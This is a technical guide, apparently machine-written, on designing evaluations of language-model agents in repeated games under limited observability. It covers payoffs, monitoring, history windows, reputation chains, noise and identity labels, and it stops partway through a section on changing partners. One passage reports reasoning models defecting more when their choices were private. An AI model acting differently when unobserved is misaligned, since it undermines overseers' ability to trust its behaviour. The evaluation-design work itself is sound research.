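# Designing Evaluations of Multi-Agent AI Interactions Under Restricted Observability

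## Repeated games and what each agent can see

A multi-agent evaluation tests how AI agents behave toward one another when the result for each depends on what the others do. Many such tests use a repeated game, in which two agents face the same simple choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Restricted observability means the evaluator limits how much of those earlier rounds each agent sees. Most of the concepts come from game theory, where economists and biologists studied players with partial information for decades before anyone tested language models this way.

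### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each scores points as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player who defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting is better either way. Two players who reason like this get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

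The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses them in most of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. With these payoffs, players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points each per round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation, so mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest combined score.

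### Repetition, strategies and equilibrium

Repetition changes the incentives, because a player who defects now may score lower in later rounds as a result. In the standard version, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, δ. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 5 rounds at δ = 0.8 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Economists also use δ to represent impatience. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth's review for physicists, includes an interest rate in δ, but points in a test earn no interest, so there δ is only the continuation probability.

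If both players know that a game will last ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Language models do not necessarily play this way. When Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated throughout, and GPT-5 defected only in the tenth.

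A history is the record of both players' actions in every round so far. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every history the player might face, including histories that never come up. Two agents that cooperate for a hundred rounds have not shown what either would do after a defection, although their strategies specify it. If each player has two actions, the number of possible histories quadruples each round, and the number of possible strategies grows much faster.

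Most of the terms for describing play come from a few simple strategies. In the table, each pair of letters shows the outcome of the last round, with the player's own action first. All of these strategies except "always defect" start by cooperating.

| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | Cooperate in every round | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect (ALLD) | Defect in every round | D | D | D | D |
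| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Copy the partner's last action | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | Copy the partner, but now and then forgive a defection | C | mostly D | C | mostly D |
| Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) | Defect only after the partner defects twice in a row | C | depends on the round before | C | depends on the round before |
| GRIM | Cooperate until either player defects, then defect for good | C | D | D | D |
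| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | Repeat the last action after 3 or 5 points, change it after 0 or 1 | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | Defect only after being exploited in the last round | C | D | C | C |

Real agents sometimes match one of these rows exactly. In the first experiment by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver and GPT-4o played GRIM in all 50 trials of each situation. Llama 3.3 was closer to generous tit-for-tat, cooperating in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited.

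GRIM is the simplest illustration of how cooperation can be an equilibrium. If both players follow it, each expects 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore worth at least as much when δ is at least 1/2. This is one case of the folk theorem, a general result that full cooperation and a great many other outcomes can each result from an equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1.

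Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires the strategies to remain best responses to each other after every possible history. When two tit-for-tat players meet at δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 points to each. The best alternative, defecting in every second round, is worth about 13.9, so neither has a reason to deviate. But if one defects by accident, tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, and from then on the two exploit each other in turn. That is worth about 13.9 points to the player who retaliates, while ignoring the accident would have restored the 15. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one. Two GRIM players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium, because once both are set to defect forever, neither gains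 by cooperating alone.

### Three kinds of monitoring

All of this assumes that each player learns exactly what the other did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. An agent has perfect monitoring if, for example, it reads "you chose C, the other agent chose D" after every round.

Under imperfect public monitoring, both players see the same signal, which only partly reveals their actions. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two firms that cooperate by holding back output and watch a market price. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both hold back, 0.8 if one cheats, and 0.1 if both cheat. A low price is therefore weak evidence that somebody cheated, and it doesn't indicate who.

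Under imperfect private monitoring, each player gets a signal that the other does not see. The classic case is the secret price cut. A firm notices that its sales have dropped but cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or demand fell, and the rival does not know what the firm noticed. If the firm retaliates, a rival that had not cut its price sees an unprovoked attack.

Cooperation gets harder to sustain along this sequence. Cavounidis and colleagues show that in the market-price example, equilibria in which the firms react only to the price never reach the full gains from cooperation, however patient the firms are. Prices are sometimes low even when nobody cheats, and the resulting punishment has to fall on both firms because the price can't be used to identify a cheater. Private signals can make cooperation even harder. If the players' private signals are independent given their actions,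 and the strategies must remain optimal for every δ close enough to 1, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

What players can see may determine whether they can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, even when payoffs and noise stay fixed. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8 in which public reports of the players' actions were wrong 20% of the time. When errors in the two reports were independent, cooperation required a δ of at least 0.81, slightly above the game's value. In a second version, the two reports always matched when the players acted alike, whether the reports were right or wrong, so a mismatch proved that one player had defected. This lowered the threshold to 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the same payoffs without noise. More than half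 of the students used the extra information, but cooperation did not rise, partly because students in the independent-error version were more lenient than the theory requires. For an evaluator, an equilibrium calculation is therefore a much more reliable guide to what a given view makes possible than to what players will do with it.

### Not seeing and not remembering

In all of these cases, a player lacks information about an event because they never observed it properly. Game theorists call this imperfect information. They call it imperfect recall when a player observed the event but has since forgotten it.

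*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both imperfect information and imperfect recall with a forgetful penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before kicking, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. The goalkeeper has imperfect information because the shooter's choice was never visible, while the shooter has imperfect recall.

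In this example, a shooter who favours one side gives the goalkeeper something to exploit. But a shooter who tosses a fresh coin at each decision fails to coordinate with herself half the time, and would do better to commit to a side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. A single coin toss before the game would give it one if the shooter could remember the result, but in this example she can't.

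Forgetting can also make randomness useful to an agent with no opponent. With perfect recall, a single agent never needs to randomise. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones with no contact between them during the day. Under a fixed rule, every copy would show the same content and the operator would learn very little, so the copies do better if each chooses at random.

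Most of game theory assumes perfect recall, an assumption that *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces to Kuhn (1953). It suits people in one respect, since they cannot decide to forget. Software can be designed to forget according to explicit rules. Human memory fails in ways that are hard to predict, but Tewolde et al. (2023) note that it is clear what an AI agent will and will not remember.

### The prompt as the observation rule

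For a language model called separately each round, the two kinds of ignorance are equivalent. Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that takes a text prompt and returns the model's reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes that interface as stateless, meaning the caller sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise documents each text generation request as independent and stateless. If the prompt for round 4 includes the partner's defection in round 3 but the prompt for round 9 omits it, the model in round 9 is in the same position as one that never received the information. It may have learned a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma in training, but its only information about this particular game is the history in the prompt.

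The evaluator's prompt therefore sets the observation rule, which determines which part of the history each agent sees before it acts. Pal and colleagues varied the history window, k, the number of most recent rounds shown, with the same five models. One prompt gave the rules, the payoffs and the previous round's outcome (k = 1), and a second added the round before that (k = 2). In the ten-round games, the prompt listed every round played so far. An evaluator can also use the prompt to create imperfect monitoring, by misreporting actions with a fixed probability. The monitoring is public if both agents receive the same report and private if a separate report is drawn for each agent.

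With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, each score corresponds to exactly one outcome, so an agent that sees its own points can work out what its partner did even if the prompt never mentions it. Bao and colleagues prevented this inference by calculating each player's points from the noisy report of the partner's action. If the prompt shows only the last outcome, without a round number, the agent also cannot tell round 7 from round 40, a condition that Tewolde and colleagues call absentmindedness.

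At the moment of the call, an agent that cannot recall an event knows as little about it as one that never saw it. But the agent that saw the event could act on it at the time, and a record of that action may still be visible. For example, if an agent playing GRIM sees only the previous round, its partner's defection in round 3 is no longer in the prompt by round 10. The agent's own defection in round 9 is still there, however, and that is enough to keep it defecting. A prompt that shows only the partner's actions removes this record too.

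The equivalence also fails if anything else carries information from one call to the next. Anthropic offers message threads, in beta, that keep the conversation on its servers. OpenAI has a Conversations API, a setting that links a request to the previous response, and, for some models, a way to bring reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. An evaluator who wants the agent to see only the prompt has to leave these features off. A notes file that the agent can reread would also undo the restriction.

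Limiting an agent's view to the last k rounds keeps its strategy simple enough to measure when k is small. With k = 1, five probabilities describe a strategy completely, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With k = 2 the number is 21, which an evaluator can still measure. But a narrower view may change what the agent does. In the one-round version of the test by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. In the two-round version, it defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. The strategies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 were Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game when one round was visible but not when two were, even though the game was practically endless in both versions.

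Showing agents no history and showing them all of it are both risky defaults. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), language models mostly did not reciprocate when they saw no history. Cooperation rose sharply for most models once they could see a few recent rounds, then declined as the visible history grew longer. A cooperation rate measured at one history length may not hold for the same model at another.

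## Choosing what to show each agent

History length is one of several choices an evaluator makes when writing the prompt. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) observe in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* that researchers who run repeated games on language models have mostly made these choices ad hoc, which makes their results hard to compare. The table lists eight of these choices, roughly in the order they come up, with an example of what an agent would read under each option.

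| Choice | What the agent might read |
|---|---|
| Whose actions to show | "You chose C", or "You chose C and the other agent chose D" |
| How many rounds back | The last round only, or the last ten |
| First-order or second-order information | "This agent refused to help its last partner", with or without "that partner had itself refused to help someone" |
| Full transcript or summary | Every earlier message, or a short table of results |
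| Accurate or noisy reports | Every action as played, or one in five reversed |
| Whether partners are identifiable | "Agent 7", "a GPT-4o agent", or "another agent" |
| Whether others will see the agent's own acts | "Future partners will see your choice", or "Your choice is anonymous" |
| Whether to explain the limits | "You can see only the last round", or nothing |

None of these has a neutral setting, and they interact. A partner's name, for example, is little use to an agent that cannot see the partner's past actions.

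### Whose actions, and how many rounds

An agent must see at least its partner's last action to reciprocate. If it sees only that, three probabilities describe its strategy, one for the opening round and one for each action the partner might have taken. Also showing the agent its own last action raises the number to five, which is still easy to measure and usually worth it. Claude Sonnet 4, which played Forgiver in the test by Pal and colleagues, responded to a partner's defection in opposite ways depending on its own last action. If the prompt had shown only the partner's action, the test could not have distinguished these two cases.

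There is more reason to show agents less in large groups, where the record of everyone's actions grows quickly and agents may draw the wrong conclusions from it. But agents can sometimes work out an action that the prompt leaves out. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and each was given a record of only its own past choices and reasoning. The game ended as soon as either agent attacked, so an agent asked for another move could infer that its partner had never attacked.

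A short window keeps the agent's strategy measurable but can hide its partner's habits. An agent that sees only the last round cannot distinguish a partner that has just defected for the first time in fifty rounds from one that always defects, so it cannot forgive the first and punish the second. A longer window fixes this but adds more situations to measure. *The Memory Curse* compared nine windows from 0 to 80 rounds, and its results are a good reason to test more than one window length.

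### A donor game with three links

Vallinder and Hughes had to make nearly all of these choices in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), and they explained several of them. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. Their results are therefore dated, but the design is still useful to work through.

The experiment concerned indirect reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how it treated others, rather than how it treated you (direct reciprocity, as in tit-for-tat). In the donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. Each round pairs every donor with one recipient. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles from round to round. A game lasts 12 rounds, though the agents do not know this. If every donor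 always gave everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average.

After each game, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then write their own, and this repeats for 10 generations. Vallinder and Hughes meant this as an idealised model of how developers and users replace AI agents that do badly. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays twice to give every agent that advantage once.

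Giving benefits a donor only if later donors know about it and reward it. Before deciding what to give a recipient, A, a donor saw the share of A's resources that A had given to B in the previous round. It also saw what B had given to C in the round before, and what C had given to D in the round before that. The chain had at most three links, and it was shorter in the first three rounds because there were fewer earlier rounds to report.

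Unlike a history window of three rounds, this showed the donor only one of A's acts. The other two links described agents the donor was not currently dealing with, to put A's act in context. A donor in round 10 could not tell whether A had been generous all game or had only just become generous.

Vallinder and Hughes limited what each agent saw because the full record of all agents' donations would have added a lot of text to every decision, and the models they tried informally couldn't make use of it. They also wanted to provide the least information that would still allow agents to develop justified punishment.

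### First-order and second-order information

The main argument for showing agents second-order information is that it lets them recognize justified punishment. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reputation rule. Under a first-order rule, an agent's reputation depends only on what it did, so helping is good and refusing is bad. Under a second-order rule, reputation also depends on the other agent's standing, so an agent can refuse to help a known defector and keep its good reputation.

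With first-order information alone, an agent that refuses to help a defector looks like a defector. Agents that punish therefore lose reputation, and agents that help everybody do at least as well as they do. Researchers call these unconditional helpers second-order free riders, because they let others punish defectors and lose reputation for it. If unconditional helpers take over, nothing stops defectors from returning. When reputations are simply good or bad, theorists have identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable, and Vallinder and Hughes note that all eight include justified punishment.

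First-order rules can still be stable against ordinary free riders if donors are well enough informed. In the standard model, where a donor gives up c to provide a benefit b, helping only those with a good record is stable against free riders if qb > c, where q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. If the benefit is twice what the donor gives up, q must exceed one half. An evaluator who hid records at random in half of all encounters would set q at exactly that threshold.

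First-order information also has the advantage of simplicity, because there are fewer situations to measure and agents have less to disagree about. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares public reputations, which everyone shares, with private ones, which each agent forms for itself. With private reputations, it found almost no cooperation under most second-order norms, because agents disagreed about who deserved help. The exceptions were norms close to the first-order rule. An evaluator who gives agents second-order information should therefore consider whether all the agents see the same record.

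Vallinder and Hughes tested their choice of a three-link chain by cutting it to one link. Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still grew over the generations, but less clearly, and the modest growth among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared. They suggest that the extra links may have made more complex norms possible, or may just have given agents more information about how generous the population was.

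One of the strategies in the paper fits the second explanation better. A randomly selected Claude agent from the tenth generation based its donation on a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on A's donation, 19% on B's and 5% on C's, and then added a fixed bonus. Suppose A gave B 30% and C gave 50%. If B gave 10%, the average is 27.2%, and if B gave 90%, it is 42.4%. So A receives less after giving 30% to a stingy agent than after giving 30% to a generous one, which is the reverse of justified punishment. This is one strategy from one agent, but it shows that agents can use second-order information in ways the evaluator did not intend.

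A better control would keep three links and draw the last two from unrelated agents. Donors would then learn just as much about the population but nothing about whether A's act was justified. Vallinder and Hughes also ran a two-link chain, which is enough to show whom A had refused and how that agent had behaved, but their discussion only compares three links with one. More recently, however, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that newer models did slightly worse with higher-order information than without it, scoring 0.227 against 0.321 on a scale from universal defection to full cooperation.

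Donors could also learn from the recipient's name and current resources, which the prompt included. Names seem to include the generation in which an agent entered the game, so a donor in generation 3 that met "1_3" could work out that its partner had survived two rounds of selection. It could also tell that a recipient with 56 units had received more than it gave away. An evaluator who wants reputation to depend on the chain alone would have to remove both the name and the resources from the prompt.

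According to the paper, the pairings are arranged so that no two agents meet twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity. That cannot hold for a full game of 12 rounds, because the six donors in one round are the six recipients in the next, so each agent has only six possible partners. The main barrier to direct reciprocity is the prompt, which doesn't show a donor what it received from a partner earlier unless that donation happens to be in the chain.

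### Full transcript or summary

Two prompts that cover the same rounds can still lead to very different behaviour. Goodyear and colleagues tested this with 18 copies of GPT-4o acting as drivers, who chose a route through a small road network in each of 40 rounds. They copied the design of a 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues with human participants.

In the simpler version there are two routes, each with a congestible segment and a fixed one. Each driver on a congestible segment loses 10 points for every driver using it, and each driver on a fixed segment loses 210. In equilibrium nine drivers take each route and everybody loses 300. The second version adds a link between the two congestible segments that takes no points, so a driver can use both and avoid the fixed losses. With only 18 drivers, nobody can lose more than 180 on a congestible segment, so a driver always loses at least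 30 fewer points on this third route than on either of the others. All 18 should therefore take it, and each then loses 360. The added link leaves everybody worse off, a result known as Braess's paradox.

Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history in two ways each, making eight formats. The history included either only the agent's own past choices or also the number of drivers on every route. It showed either the agent's payoff (400 points minus the cost) or its regret, which is how many more points the best route would have earned given what the others did. It was presented either as the full chat so far, including the agent's own earlier replies, or as a summary listing the results of each round. The table gives the mean number of agents, out of 18, on the equilibrium route in the three-route game.

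| Format | Own choices only | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat with payoffs | 8.25 | 4.74 |
| Full chat with regret | 17.52 | 9.90 |
| Summary with payoffs | 15.90 | 10.88 |
| Summary with regret | 17.71 | 17.36 |

The human subjects averaged 14.82. Choosing at random would put 6 drivers on each route, so the agents that saw the full chat, payoffs and everyone's choices did worse than chance at finding a route that is always best. Agents running the same model almost always found it when they saw a summary of their own choices and regret.

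All eight formats used GPT-4o, so a number closer to 18 reflects a more helpful prompt rather than a better agent. Showing regret is especially helpful because the evaluator has then already done the calculation that the test was supposed to require. The third route always has a regret of zero and the other two always have at least 30, so an agent can find the equilibrium by looking for zeros, without understanding the network.

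It is also not obvious that an evaluator should want equilibrium play. If the drivers had ignored the new road and split evenly, each would have earned 100 points a round instead of 40. Taking the third route is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because it is the correct choice for each driver but leaves the group worse off. A score of 17.71 would therefore be bad on a test of cooperation.

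The comparison with people also depends on the format. According to the instructions, which Goodyear and colleagues adapted from the human experiment, drivers learn their payoff and the number of drivers on each route after every round. If that is what the human subjects saw, the closest matches are the two formats with payoffs and everyone's choices, where the agents averaged 4.74 and 10.88, both further from equilibrium than the human result. In the formats where agents came closer to equilibrium than people did, they received a different kind of feedback, or less of it.

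Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' reasoning and offer tentative explanations for why agents behaved differently under each format. Agents with the full chat often reacted only to the latest round. Agents that saw everyone's choices tried to predict where the crowd would go next, and then sometimes followed it instead of avoiding it. The full chat is longer than the summary and also contains the agent's own earlier reasoning, which the agent may repeat. To find out whether length or old reasoning matters, an evaluator would need a third format that keeps the full record of play but omits the agent's replies.

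The "own choices only" formats leave driver counts out of the prompt, which makes them harder to use, but an agent can still work out some of them from its own payoff. In the two-route game, a driver's payoff is 190 minus 10 for each driver on the chosen route, so a payoff of 60 means 13 drivers took that route and 5 took the other. On the third route of the larger network, the payoff is 220 minus 10 for each driver taking it, so a driver there can also calculate how many took that route.

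Averages can also hide large swings between rounds. In the two-route game, every format produced a mean reasonably close to the equilibrium of nine drivers per route, and the full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices averaged 9.03 and 8.97. But in any one round, the less-used route typically had only about 15% of the drivers in the full-chat formats, compared with about 40% with summaries, because agents with the full chat kept switching together from one route to the other.

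A summary is shorter and more consistent than a full transcript, and it lets the evaluator control exactly what the agent knows. A transcript is closer to how many deployed agents work, since they often keep their whole conversation in context. To predict behaviour in a particular product, the evaluator should use that product's prompt format, even if another format makes the agent look more competent.

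### Accurate or noisy reports

Accurate reports make results easier to interpret, because agents are always responding to something that really happened. Noisy reports are more realistic in many settings. Occasional errors also let evaluators see how agents forgive or retaliate, even when those agents would otherwise always cooperate.

An error can affect an agent's action or the report of that action. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton et al., September 2026) studies corrupted reports and shows why the difference matters. Groups of agents played a stag hunt in which each agent chose Stag or Hare. Hare always earned 2 points. Stag earned 4 if enough agents chose it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better choice only for an agent that trusted the others. The agents chose in turn and could read all earlier choices, each with a one-sentence justification.

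In each group, the simulator picked some agents at random and reversed their choices. If one of them chose Stag, the public transcript recorded Hare, and the same model wrote a matching justification in a second call. The other agents did not know about the reversals. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and each group contained copies of a single model.

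In groups of five that needed three Stags, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the simulator reversed one agent's choices and 12% of the time when it reversed four agents' choices. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals, not from a collapse of trust. Liu and colleagues also kept the original choices, and those made in the four-agent condition would have produced a successful hunt 78% of the time. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator reverses four of them, only one Stag is left.

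The reversal changed both the action that counted and the transcript, so the transcript accurately recorded what was played but misrepresented what the agents had meant to do. Game theorists would call this noise in the actions, as when a player's hand slips, rather than imperfect monitoring. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of unreliable observation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Isolating that effect would require carrying out the agents' chosen actions, showing a false transcript, and designing the scores so that players can't infer the real actions from them.

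The agents did respond to what they read. An honest agent's chance of choosing Stag was 50 percentage points higher when all the choices it could see were Stag than when none were, although this is a correlation. They may not have responded enough, because with four agents reversed, honest agents averaged 1.44 points per turn and would have earned 2 by always choosing Hare. This is partly because the prompt gave them the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium.

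A less obvious side effect was that the noise altered agents' records of their own choices. The agents' only memory was the transcript, so from the second round on, an agent whose choice the simulator had reversed would read that it had chosen Hare, with a reason it never gave. The 78% figure includes choices by these agents. An evaluator who adds noise has to decide whether to apply it to an agent's record of its own actions, and it is usually cleaner to keep that record accurate.

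The kind of noise also matters. Anyone who knows which agents are affected can recover their true choices from reports that are always reversed, but a random report provides no information. When the simulator replaced the affected agents' choices with random ones, the hunt success rate was 21 percentage points higher in the first round and 16 points higher in the second, with little or no difference after that.

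### Whether partners are identifiable

In a two-player game with a fixed partner, an agent knows whom it is dealing with even if the partner has no name. In larger groups, direct reciprocity depends on agents recognising partners they have met before. A neutral label such as "Agent 7" is enough for this and conveys little else about the partner.

Labels that reveal what kind of model a partner is can have a much larger effect on behavior. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran groups of 9 to 25 open-weight models from up to five families. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into clusters with the same label, even though nothing in the task rewarded this. They also used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. Neither effect appeared without the labels.

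That is a strong reason to leave model names out by default. But if agents will see them in deployment, hiding them would remove a real source of conflict from the test. An evaluation can address this by running both versions. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) did this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Pairs of models played under both a "name" and a "no-name" condition.

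The value of showing agents a partner's identity also depends on how much of the partner's history they can see. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* studied agents that learn by trial and error and can choose their partners. In the 2026 experiments, mutual cooperation did not become common when agents saw a partner's identity and only its last action. When they saw five or ten past actions, they relied less on identity. An evaluator who shortens the visible history may therefore make agents pay more attention to identity.

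Full anonymity is also possible. In one test in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five agents all played each other repeatedly and saw the history of the current match and anonymous records of earlier ones. This prevents agents from building a reputation with particular partners. But the prompt printed in the paper lists each earlier match as a separate sequence of moves, so an agent with an unusual style might still be recognisable. Showing only overall counts of cooperation and defection would make this less likely.

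### Whether others will see the agent's own acts

What an agent believes others will know about it can also affect its behaviour, even if everything else in the prompt stays the same. In May 2026, Jung and colleagues tested this with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent read its opponent's public reputation score, from −5 to +5, and a short record of the opponent's moves. In half of the trials it also read that its own choice would be public and would raise or lower its reputation by one point, and in the other half it read that its choice was anonymous.

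Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. Their cooperation rate was 0.116 higher when the choice was public. For two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.039 higher. Each group had 500 trials in each of the two conditions, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.06. The effect is therefore fairly clear for the reasoning models, but the difference for the instruction-tuned models could be due to chance.

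Both effects were much smaller than the effect of the opponent's reputation. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring opponents 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often. All five models are small and open-weight, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in the strongest current systems.

The public notice told the agent that others would see its choice, but it also included a scoring rule under which cooperating was good and defecting was bad. Some agents may have cooperated because the rule indicated which answer was approved. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding a version that makes the choice public without scoring it.

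Anonymity is better for finding out what an agent does when it has no reputation to protect, which may be the more worrying case. The reasoning models sometimes defected more against an opponent with the top score of +5 than against one with +4, but only when their choices were private. Public choices better represent markets and platforms where agents leave reviews or transaction records. They are also necessary in a longer game with indirect reciprocity, because an agent that believes nobody will learn of its generosity has no strategic reason to be generous.

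### Whether to explain the limits

If the prompt shows one past round without explanation, an agent might reasonably conclude that the game has just started. It might also assume that its partner can see the full history when the partner can't. Explaining the limits on what each agent can see avoids these misunderstandings and matches most game theory, where players know the rules about who observes what.

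Vallinder and Hughes gave agents a detailed explanation of the limits on what they could see. When agents wrote their strategies before the game, the prompt described the three-link chain, included the warning "You do NOT have access to multiple rounds of information about A directly", and went through an example. Agents had to commit to these strategies, so a misunderstanding would have affected every round. Agents did sometimes plan around information they would never have when the prompt didn't mention that it was unavailable. One Claude strategy raised donations in the final 14% of rounds, although the agent could not know when those were.

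The argument against explaining is that an explanation can change behaviour too. Chupilkin ran the same attack-or-wait game with the same maximum of ten periods and changed only what agents knew about its length. When they believed the number of periods was unknown, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. When they knew it was exactly ten, every game did. Knowing when the game ends has an obvious strategic use, so a sentence about a history window would probably matter less, but it could still have an effect.

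Agents may also need to know what their partners know. In one prompt, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells the agent that its opponent knows the same rules, payoffs and continuation probability, and that either player may occasionally take an unintended action. This warning gives the agent a reason to forgive an isolated defection, which even a forgiving agent might otherwise take as deliberate. But the warning is also a hint, and the evaluator may end up measuring how well the agent follows it.

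Whatever the evaluator chooses to show, the explanation given to the agents has to match the information they receive. Goodyear and colleagues report that every call included instructions telling agents they would get the number of drivers on each route, but half of the formats left those numbers out.

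## Checking that the behaviour of interest is still possible

Before running games, an evaluator should work out whether a self-interested agent could rationally cooperate under the chosen observation rule. If not, an agent that defects may simply be responding sensibly to the rule, and it might behave differently under another one.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) describes a donation game in which no two agents met twice. When donors could not find out how their partners had treated others, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode never helped anyone. When recipients could post public messages about donors, it helped every time. An evaluator who ran only the version without messages might have concluded that the model was uncooperative, even though a self-interested agent had no reason to help in that version.

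When a rule makes cooperation irrational, an evaluator can learn more from cooperation than from defection. GPT-4o Mini helped in 36% of rounds without the messages. Self-interest can't explain that, so the model was either generous or confused about the game. Such a rule is therefore useful as a control, provided the evaluator also tests one that makes cooperation rational.

The check is a calculation that compares what an agent gains by defecting now with what it loses later, when others respond to the part of its record they can see.

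### A fixed partner

In the prisoner's dilemma from Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark, each player earns 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator earns 0. The calculation for GRIM is the same as with Axelrod's payoffs. Against GRIM, cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ) points and defecting from the first round on earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is rational when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting earns 7.

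In general, the threshold is the one-round gain from defecting divided by the difference between the exploiter's payoff and the mutual-defection payoff. This gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 here and (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 with Axelrod's payoffs. GRIM suits this test because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so if GRIM can't sustain constant cooperation at some δ, no other strategy can.

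With a fixed partner, GRIM needs only one visible round if the prompt shows both players' actions, because the players' latest defections are still visible after the first one has left the window. The threshold is still 0.5, and it is a subgame perfect equilibrium for both agents to play this way.

If the prompt shows only the partner's last action, this no longer works. Tit-for-tat is still available, but it has the same weakness as with Axelrod's payoffs. At δ = 0.8, retaliating after an accidental defection is worth about 8.3 points, while ignoring it is worth 10. The two are equal only at δ = 0.5.

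A more forgiving strategy can solve this, but only if it randomises very precisely. Suppose an agent always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability f. Its partner gains 1 point by defecting now, and in the next round it loses 2 points with probability 1 − f. At δ = 0.8 the expected loss is 1.6(1 − f), which equals the gain when f is 0.375. Each player is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither has a reason to depart from the strategy. But with the same f and a slightly different δ, they are no longer indifferent. As Cavounidis and colleagues note, Kalai, Samet and Stanford proved in 1988 that strategies based only on the partner's actions cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they have to work for a range of nearby values of δ.

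Evaluators usually state δ in the prompt, so an agent could in principle calculate the 37.5%, but it would still have no positive reason to choose that number over any other. Showing both players' last actions avoids the problem and takes very little effort.

### Changing partners

When partners change every round, an agent cannot learn about its new partner from its own last game. It has to rely on the information in the prompt about the partner's dealings with others, which makes punishment harder to interpret.

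Suppose agent X always defects. Agent Y meets X, sees its record and defects to punish it. Agent Z then meets Y. If Z sees only first-order information, it learns that Y defected in the last round but not that Y's partner was a defector, so it can't tell Y from X.

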